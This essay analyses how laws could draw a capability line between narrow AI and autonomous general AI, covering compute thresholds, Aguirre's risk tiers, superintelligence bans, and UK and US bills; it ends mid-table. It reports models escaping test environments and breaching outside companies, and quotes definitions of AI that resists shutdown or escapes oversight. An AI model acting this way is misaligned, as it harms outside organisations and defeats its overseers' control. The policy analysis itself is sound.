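# Drawing a legal line between narrow AI and autonomous general AI: definition, measurement and enforcement

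## What is a capability line, and what would it replace?

A capability line is a legal boundary based on what an AI system can do. The law restricts or forbids systems on one side of it and leaves those on the other alone. Most existing rules on AI depend on what people use the system for, how much computing power went into it, or how big the company behind it is. Some lawmakers, researchers and campaigners want rules based on capability instead. The strongest version of their proposal would permit narrow tools and would license or forbid systems that are both general and autonomous.

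A chess engine takes in a position and returns a better move than any human would find, but it can do nothing else, so a regulator has almost nothing to ask about it. A driverless taxi can kill someone, so a regulator needs to ask which streets it drives on, in what weather, how often it crashes compared with a human driver, and who pays when it does. These are all questions about driving, and a driving record can answer much of what the regulator needs to know. An AI agent that writes and runs computer code is harder to regulate, because the same program can build a shop's website and look for security holes in a hospital's network. Its purpose depends on what the next user types, so the regulator has to ask what it can do, and how much of that it can do without supervision.

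The chess engine and the taxi are both *narrow AI*, meaning each is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The coding agent runs on *general-purpose AI*, a model competent at many distinct tasks without being built separately for each. The border between the two is less clear than the chess example suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that 30 countries commissioned after a 2023 summit, counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, though a lawmaker might well have considered it a harmless narrow tool. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. The report includes it because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as finding the sites where small molecules bind.

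*Autonomy*, a separate property, is how far a system can pursue a goal without a human directing the steps. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 described it as whether a system can decide things "without ongoing human guidance". The taxi has a lot of autonomy and very little generality, while a chatbot that only answers questions is the reverse. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent copes with uncertain outcomes and works "with little to no human oversight". An agent built on a general-purpose model is both general and autonomous, and the strictest proposals target that combination.

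### Models and scaffolds

A model, such as GPT-5, is only the trained part of a product. ChatGPT is a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns is its *scaffold* (engineers also say *harness*), and in the coding agent it works as a loop. The scaffold passes the model a request. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This repeats until the job is done or someone stops it. Without the scaffold, the same model can still explain how to fix a bug but can't fix it.

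So a capability belongs to a model together with its scaffold, and the claim "this model can do X" is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about behaviour, that a bare model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to what an agent built on it does. The agent gets different inputs, produces different outputs and keeps interacting with its surroundings, and its internal processing may differ too. The paper acknowledges that its case is preliminary, and it concerns safe conduct rather than ability, but a regulator who tests only the bare model could misjudge the agent's capabilities in the same way.

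*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading companies, already uses a definition that covers both models and systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition that covers only models. The difference matters for a legal line because the same model could fall below the line in one product and above it in another. Someone else could also push it over the line by writing a better scaffold long after the developer had finished testing. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to judge a model with the scaffold its developer shipped or with the best one anybody could build.

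### Four things a rule can attach to

A rule can apply to how an AI system is used. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a paper on automation inside organisations, notes that the European Union's AI Act treats employment decisions as a high-risk application and requires human oversight of them. A hiring tool falls under that rule because it is used for hiring, whatever model it contains. The United Kingdom goes further. According to the House of Lords Library, it has no AI-specific legislation, and existing legal frameworks govern AI in the context of its use.

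The line can be based on an input, in practice training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. *Recital 111* of the Act, which explains this threshold, calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve.

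A legal line can attach to the developer. American law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely, whatever they do with the money. *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, would identify frontier AI developers by their annual spending on AI research and require them to disclose how they test for and reduce risks.

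A legal line can also attach to the capability itself, and the AI Act does this too. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to establish with technical tools and methods.

The two EU rules about models are parts of one scheme. Legislators care about capability, and they use compute as a proxy for it because compute is easy to measure. The recital reflects this by calling for thresholds that are strong predictors of a model's generality and capabilities. According to the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, so the capability line is relative and rises whenever the best models improve. This is tolerable when the consequence is extra duties for the developers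 of those models. But a ban with a relative line would forbid a system this year and could permit the identical system a few years later, once its rivals had overtaken it.

### What a threshold does

Whichever of these a legislator picks, the rule is usually a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more regulatory scrutiny to anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. Consumer law on lead in children's products works this way. A laboratory measures the lead in a toy, and the limit is 100 parts per million.

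Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold sorts systems into two groups. Suppose a test scores AI systems from 0 to 100 and the law draws its line at 70. Systems that score 69 and 71 are about equally dangerous, and might swap places if tested again, yet the law puts them in different categories. Bommasani and colleagues add that a threshold inevitably centres on what people can measure, even where the measurement captures only part of the risk. They regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and they want lawmakers to be able to change the number or replace the metric altogether as the technology changes.

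They group the options slightly differently from the list above, into properties of the developer, the cost of development, the model and its impact, such as how many people use it. The EU's Digital Services Act has an impact threshold of 45 million monthly users. Their practical tests for each option are more useful here. They ask whether people can agree on how to measure it and whether an outsider can check the result. They point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, so hardly any complied.

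The measures also become available at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results are available only once the model exists, and evidence of its effects on society only after people start using it. Regulators therefore can't measure a model against a capability line before it is trained, which is a problem if they want to prevent it from being built.

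### Reporting, safeguards and bans

The California Report's default advice is to match the threshold to its purpose, and people want a capability line for at least three quite different purposes.

The mildest use of a capability line is to impose reporting duties on developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, did this with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A line can also trigger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which certain capabilities require stronger security and tighter controls on release, though these are the companies' own policies and not law. Finally, a line can ban a system outright, as a US bill of September 2026 would do with superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports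 that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

How accurate the line has to be depends on what it is used for. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish process regulation, which governs *how* developers do things, from substantive regulation, which governs *what* they may do. Their example of a process rule is a duty to register any system whose development passes some level of cost or compute. If a badly chosen threshold catches a company that poses no danger, the company fills in some unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues call this downside practically negligible next to the long list of risks that AI poses to society. For rules that stop developers from deploying certain models in certain ways, they want careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time. They also accept that limited scientific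 understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone such rules.

If a reporting line misses a dangerous system, the government stays unaware of it for a while and can correct the threshold the next year, but if a ban misses one, what the law was meant to prevent has happened. A ban that covers the wrong system also does harm, because the public loses the system's benefits and its developers may face prosecution because of a two-point difference in a test score. Safeguard requirements fall in between, since an unnecessary one wastes money and causes delay but still allows the system to exist.

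Crude proxies are therefore more defensible for the lighter purposes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter, much as American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant has passed some concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment. It expresses general reservations about letting compute determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. Bommasani and colleagues likewise conclude that compute works best, if at all, for identifying with little effort who deserves closer scrutiny.

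A supporter of a ban could reply that if missing a superintelligence would be a catastrophe, and wrongly forbidding a system only a loss, then the line should be set low, with a wide margin for error. That seems right as far as it goes, but a wide margin would also forbid systems that pose no such danger, and the proposal's appeal depends on leaving those alone.

### Why capability at all?

One argument for going beyond rules about use is that a general model has no particular use to regulate. The AI Act's definition, which Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, describes a model that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that others can build into many different products. A rule about hiring covers a hiring tool built on the model, and a rule about medical devices covers a diagnostic tool. Neither rule covers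 what the underlying model could do for someone outside any regulated trade who wants to break into a network. Criminal law applies to that person, but mostly after the break-in.

A capability line would not fix unfair hiring software, which is a problem whether it runs on a general-purpose model or a spreadsheet formula. Rules about particular uses would therefore still be needed. For general systems, the line could replace compute as the proxy for capability, and regulators would no longer have to rely on rules about use alone.

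The other answer is that some harms can occur before deployment. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, makes this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model can endanger outsiders while it is still in the laboratory, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Laboratories can also keep a model for a long time before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it.

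This was mostly a forecast when METR wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, an outside company. Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own in which models under test got into other organisations' systems. A rule about hiring, driving or medicine would not have covered any of these models, because nobody had yet used them for those purposes.

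A capability rule doesn't automatically cover models still in development, though. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. So the legislator has to choose when the line applies as well as which capability it describes. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and METR points out that once it does exist, stopping further training does not remove the risk of theft. METR proposes forecasting capabilities before training and testing for dangerous ones earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. The US bill uses two triggers. As The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, a compute figure of 10²⁵ operations generally determines which systems fall under a temporary pause on development, and a description of capability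 determines what the permanent ban covers.

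## Who proposes such a line, and what would it allow and forbid?

Most proposals to restrict AI by capability come from people who fear that very advanced AI would escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) comes closest to drawing the line between narrow tools and autonomous general systems, and it sets out the rules in some detail. Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, but he wrote the essay in his own name. The Institute itself, the campaign group ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would instead draw the line at superintelligence, which they want to ban.

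### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI at roughly human level. Aguirre objects that there is no single human level, because people vary, and that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks while trailing them at others. He suggests that AGI stand for *autonomous general intelligence* instead. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as the breadth of tasks a system can handle, including new ones, and intelligence as how well it does them.

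Many systems have only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but its task is narrow and takes little skill. A small language model is general without being autonomous or very capable. DeepMind's AlphaGo beats every human at Go but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and harder to manage. A self-driving car can be both autonomous and highly skilled at driving. A personal assistant could be general and autonomous but not especially clever, and an "oracle" could answer hard questions on any subject without taking any action. Aguirre would allow all of these, with more supervision for systems that have more of the properties.

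Aguirre's worry about the combination makes sense if each property removes a different check. A general model can surprise its makers with a new ability, as GPT-4 did when it was only supposed to generate text accurately, whereas a chess program can surprise them only with a move. If a general model just answers questions, a person still decides what to do with the answers, but an autonomous one acts on them itself. And if the model is more capable than its supervisors, they can't follow what it is doing well enough to step in. Aguirre compares these supervisors to a chief executive whose staff works a hundred times faster than she does. So far only humans have all three properties, and he argues that a system with all three could replace workers outright, including the researchers who build AI.

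Aguirre accepts that there is a case for thinking expert-level general AI manageable even when it is autonomous, since societies already manage large numbers of clever people with plans of their own. He answers that AI wouldn't stay at that level, because competition and the systems' own work on AI research would push it further. Someone who doubts this has less reason to put the line where he does. But Aguirre also expects mass unemployment and a dangerous concentration of power, and neither requires AI to advance beyond expert level.

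The combination doesn't cover every danger either. In a footnote, Aguirre says that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

### Five tiers of regulation

Aguirre sorts systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, with one set of duties for training a system and another for deploying it.

RT-0 covers AI that is weak in all three properties and places no requirements on its developers. A system that is strong in one property falls into RT-1. Anyone may train such a system, but depending on the risk and the use, national authorities may want a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, before it is deployed. AlphaFold would presumably fall into RT-1, because on his account it matches experts at its task but is neither general nor autonomous.

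A system in RT-2 is strong in two properties, and its developer must register with the national authority before training it. To deploy it, the developer needs an approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. The system must also undergo independent audits in which outsiders attack it with and without access to its internals. Some fairly harmless systems end up in this tier. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. A driverless taxi that drives as well as an expert would also qualify, because it is autonomous and highly competent.

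RT-3 covers systems strong in all three. The authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. Before deployment, the safety case must guarantee that the risk stays within bounds, and the system must meet specifications that include a kill switch nobody can remove, resistance to malicious use and alignment with human values.

RT-4 covers any model that also exceeds one of two limits on computation. Nobody may train or deploy such a model until an international agreement lifts the limit.

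The essay aims to close off systems that combine all three properties, but its proposal formally places them in a licensing tier. The only outright ban depends on a count of arithmetic operations. Aguirre expects developers to stay out of RT-3 until they can make such systems trustworthy and controllable. But if the licensing authority accepted a weak safety case under commercial or military pressure, an autonomous general system would become legal.

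### The caps on computation

The first cap limits the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ operations. That is about 50 times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4 and was more than any model had used when he wrote. The second limits a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations per second. Both are starting values that regulators could adjust. Separate reporting duties begin at 10²⁵ total operations or 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the combined speed of a thousand Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

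The speed cap would begin to restrict a system like OpenAI's o3 at about the point where it solved the puzzles of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, as fast as a person. Aguirre estimates that o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ operations per second to do this. Reasoning models do a great deal of computation before they answer. To produce text at human speed, he estimates, a model needs only about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is far below the cap.

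His counting rules are meant to stop developers from evading the cap by splitting computation between models. The total covers every computation that could have changed the output, including the training of any other model whose output went into the training data. If a developer trains a large model with 9×10²⁶ operations and then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 2×10²⁶, each run is below the cap, but the smaller model is illegal because its total is 1.1×10²⁷.

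Aguirre uses compute because he thinks a prohibition needs crisp definitions, and he doesn't have one for AGI. He admits that no existing definition will get everyone to agree on whether or when AGI exists. A company could argue for years about whether its system is strongly autonomous, but it would have much less room to dispute whether a training run used 2×10²⁷ operations. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

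The cap, as Aguirre words it, applies to any AI output, so it stops very large systems even if their developers describe them as narrow, but it does nothing about a smaller system that regulators have wrongly placed in a lower tier. Aguirre says that unless the cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. Better algorithms would also weaken it. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations could achieve after five years what had once taken 10²⁷. The international agency he proposes could lower the cap in response, but he accepts that compute might eventually become irrelevant, in which case regulators would need a regime based on risk or capability.

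### Liability and its exemptions

Because regulation takes years, Aguirre wants legislators to start with liability. Developers and operators of systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous would face *strict* liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. American law already treats explosives this way. Liability would be *joint and several*, so any responsible company could be made to pay for all the harm, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

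A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. An agency, or an auditor it has credentialed, would have to approve the safety case.

Aguirre also exempts small systems, with a threshold at least ten times below the caps, so no more than 10²⁶ operations in total and 10¹⁹ per second. To claim the exemption, a developer only has to supply credible estimates of the compute. The threshold is generous enough to cover GPT-4, and it would also cover a later agent that was strong in all three properties but took little compute to train. The exemption spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means the compute proxy takes precedence over the capability definition in exactly the cases where better algorithms have made the proxy unreliable.

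### What would "strong" mean to a regulator?

In Aguirre's scheme, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

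He gives examples and counterexamples of each but no test or numerical threshold. Suppose a regulator has to classify a coding agent that works for an hour and then asks a person to click "approve". She would have to decide for herself how many steps count as many and whether one click an hour is significant oversight.

Aguirre's examples don't always clarify the line. He uses AlphaFold as an example of a system that lacks generality, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose. He uses GPT-4 as an example of a system that lacks autonomy, but he also writes that wrappers can turn language models into agents, and he mentions AutoGPT, an early scaffold that did this with GPT-4. He could fairly reply that those agents were too unreliable to count, but a regulator would then need to know how reliable an agent must be to qualify as autonomous.

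A smaller mismatch is that the tiers define intelligence by what a model does *best*, while the liability exemption for weak AI depends on the tasks the model is *intended* for. A model sold as a customer-service assistant that was mediocre at that job but an expert programmer could be strong under the tiers and weak under the liability exemption.

Aguirre leaves the definitions to consortia of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies. Industries often write their own technical standards, but here the companies would help define the terms that determine whether they face strict liability. His scheme is best read as describing what regulators should measure, but it doesn't yet explain how.

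### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. Early signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 70,000 people have since signed the statement.

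The prohibition is a single sentence that does not define superintelligence. The introduction describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Everything below that level stays legal, and the introduction describes AI tools favourably. The statement sets no condition about autonomy, and the signatories name nobody to decide when a system has crossed the line or when the two conditions for lifting the ban hold. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi cites the organisers' polling, in which 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Those figures measure support for the ban, not the public support for building superintelligence that lifting it would require.

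ControlAI takes a similar position and lobbies legislators directly. Its British statement, which *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reproduces, praises "specialised AIs" that advance science and medicine and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The article counts 125 parliamentary signatories. The statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems but doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes further and asks the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, made the same demand of governments generally in a September 2026 opinion piece for TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

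ControlAI would leave specialised AI legal, and it tells German legislators that many AI systems are benign. It doesn't say in its statements what would happen to general-purpose assistants that are neither specialised nor superintelligent, which include most of the AI products people use. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, the Canadian text describes superintelligent AI as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. This description includes autonomy, but it identifies the forbidden system by the damage it could do, and a regulator would want to identify such a system before it did any. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty that Miotti co-wrote, was more concrete. It set a "Moratorium Threshold" of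 computing power that no country could exceed and a "Danger Threshold" that triggered regulation.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI takes the compute approach much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, but the treaty doesn't require a test. It presumes that any unauthorised development over its training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so in practice the limits determine what is forbidden.

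Signatories would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For models that already exist, they would ban further training above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Below 10²², anyone could train what they liked. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the rules by accident.

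The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The temporary pause in the US bill falls between the two, at 10²⁵ operations. The ban would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10²⁴ operations to train and that nobody regards as a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system and because better algorithms keep making it possible to train more capable models with the same number of operations. They would rather limit capability directly, but point out that no one can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. To slow the improvement in algorithms, they would also restrict research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI.

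Under the treaty, people could still run existing models, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the narrow applications that the research restrictions would permit. The treaty's technical body could also exempt specific activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ operations. Compute alone doesn't distinguish narrow models from general ones, so the treaty relies on this exemption to make the distinction. The body's director-general would decide which activities are safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto, but the draft gives no test of narrowness.

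Autonomy hardly features. Putting an existing model into a better scaffold wouldn't change its parameters, so it wouldn't count as training, however autonomous the resulting agent became.

| Proposal | What it forbids | What marks the boundary | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Models above the compute caps; systems strong in all three properties need a licence | 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ per second; for the licence, a description of "strong" | International agreement to raise the cap, for example after provable safety guarantees |
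| Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | Outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, with no measure | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| ControlAI | Superintelligent AI, in the Canadian statement | Ability to escape oversight and compromise national security, with no measure | The British statement gives no condition |
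| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for existing models; research towards superintelligence | Training compute, with exemptions for approved activities | Possibly a years-long record of solving alignment problems, consensus on methods, and controls on misuse |

Two hypothetical systems show how much these proposals differ. The first is an agent that can do most office jobs unsupervised, as well as a good professional. It was trained with 10²⁶ operations. Aguirre would require a licence for it. The Statement would not restrict it, because it doesn't outperform all humans. Scher and colleagues would ban training it, but if it already existed when the treaty took effect, its owner could keep running it in a monitored facility.

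The second system is better than any human at every intellectual task, but it only answers questions. The Statement would forbid it. Under Aguirre's tiers it is strong in two properties, so a developer could deploy it below the caps with a safety case and audits. This would not apply if someone could easily turn the system into an agent, which he thinks may be hard to prevent. Under MIRI's draft, its legality would depend on how much computation went into training it.

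## How have draft laws worded the line?

Legislators who want to imprison people for building superintelligence have to define it, because developers need to know in advance what would be a crime. Two bills from September 2026 would make building it a crime. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had defined superintelligence in a bill that would have the government study it without banning it. None of the three bills is law.

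Drafters can define superintelligence by comparing it with people or by describing the damage it could do. The Future of Life Institute uses comparison when it writes of outperforming all humans. Sobel's bill relies on damage alone, Hawley and Blumenthal mostly use comparison, and Sanders and Casar use both.

### The British bill

ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section 3 of the published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must come from the system's capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they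 do their jobs.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition as Sobel introduced it. That definition differs from the draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities", although ControlAI may have revised other clauses before the bill reached Parliament.

Section 3 doesn't mention intelligence, the range of tasks a system can do, or whether it acts alone. According to Pinsent Masons, when Sobel presented the bill he described superintelligent AI as able to improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. The bill's legal definition of superintelligence includes none of these abilities. It would cover a narrow system that threatened the authorities but not a system with all three abilities that posed them no threat.

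"Circumvent" is probably the weakest of the five verbs, and because they are joined by "or", meeting one is enough. Criminals often circumvent the police without endangering national security. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends mostly on "serious damage", which ControlAI leaves undefined. A court would also have to decide what "can cause" means when a person is operating the system. The draft has a test elsewhere for whether an AI does something independently, but section 3 doesn't use it, so a hacking tool might qualify even if soldiers direct everything it does.

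Sobel has also argued for a separate amendment that would give Britain an AI "kill switch". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the text, which defines superintelligence in the same terms as the group's Canadian statement. That definition is also about outcomes, but it is narrower than section 3. A system must be able to autonomously compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability, so the definition would not cover the tool controlled by soldiers.

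The government declined to back Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it but left room for narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. The bill was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

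### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between announcing their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiling it on 23 September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

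Both changes narrow the ban. A model that writes, translates, programs and answers exam questions about as well as an educated adult arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the first wording could have outlawed chatbots that were already on sale. The second wording would ban a model only if it were better than people in more than half of all domains.

Each version also has an alternative condition based on outcome. In the first, Sanders and Casar covered systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later release refers to destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It omits "undermining", which is much broader than "overthrowing". A system that produces convincing propaganda might undermine a government without any chance of overthrowing it.

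The word "or" separates the comparison with people from the outcome, so an AI that met either test would be illegal. This would include a harmless AI that was better than people at most things, and a narrow system that could destroy humanity.

These are the sponsors' summaries, and the bill's own definitions may be more exact. The Associated Press saw the bill before its release, and its paraphrase in the Los Angeles Times refers to a system able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. That suggests the bill kept a phrase the press release left out.

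The first summary also covers a system that someone can "easily" modify to have the forbidden abilities. This partly settles whether to judge a model with the scaffold its developer shipped or with the best one anybody could build. A developer couldn't escape the ban by selling a bare model if a customer could add the missing tools in an afternoon. But the summary doesn't define "easily", which could mean an afternoon's work for a hobbyist or a month's work for a well-funded laboratory.

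The bill's pause on "advanced" AI depends on the compute figure of 10²⁵ operations, not on either description. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would end once a new federal department had safety rules and a review process in place, while the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Landes, Democrats have since won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and the Senate and House versions are still in committee. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs and could change the definition again.

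### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an AI is a superintelligence only if it has, or someone could easily modify it to have, "all of" three characteristics. The first is that it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives. The second is that it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. The third is that it can "potentially" change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly" get around human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

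Of all the bills, this comes closest to Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The first condition covers autonomy, and the second covers generality and intelligence. The third is looser than it first appears, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" each lower the standard of proof. An agent that can rewrite the code of its own scaffold might satisfy much of that condition.

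Sanders and Casar's first summary closely follows the second of these conditions, the comparison with humans, including the phrase about easy modification. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires all three conditions, but the summary had a far wider definition because it made the comparison sufficient by itself and replaced "most" with "a broad range". Sanders and Casar later went back to "most".

The vagueness of Hawley and Blumenthal's definition matters less because the definition forbids nothing. A testing programme at the Department of Energy would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would propose ways to respond, possibly including nationalisation. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part, and could not deploy those systems without doing so. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of these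 "advanced" systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This protects developers from sudden rule changes, but it also makes the compute threshold slow to adjust as algorithms improve.

### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

"Superintelligence" usually means a theoretical AI that would surpass even artificial general intelligence, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) defines it. President Trump applies the term to AI in general. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he had directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

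Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which includes chess engines and spam filters. This would not change what the bills cover, because each has its own definition. But if a contract, regulation or treaty used the term without defining it, the term could refer either to every AI product in use or to systems that may not exist yet. Negotiators who agreed to limit "super intelligence" would need to check that they meant the same systems.

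### Six systems under the definitions

The differences between the bills are easier to see with particular systems. Suppose a regulator has to classify six systems: a chess engine; a protein-structure predictor like AlphaFold; a driverless taxi; a leading chat model with no tools; the same chat model in a scaffold that lets it run code and use the internet for hours; and a system that breaks into computer networks without help but can do nothing else. The table leaves out the bills' separate rules on precursors and compute.

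| System | UK bill, section 3 | Sanders–Casar, 3 September | Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Hawley–Blumenthal | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | "a broad range", "most domains" |
| Protein-structure predictor | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | "a broad range", "most domains" |
| Driverless taxi | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | "most domains", "broad objectives" |
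| Chat model without tools | Disputed, probably outside | Probably inside | Disputed | Disputed | "can cause", "match", "exceeds", "easily" |
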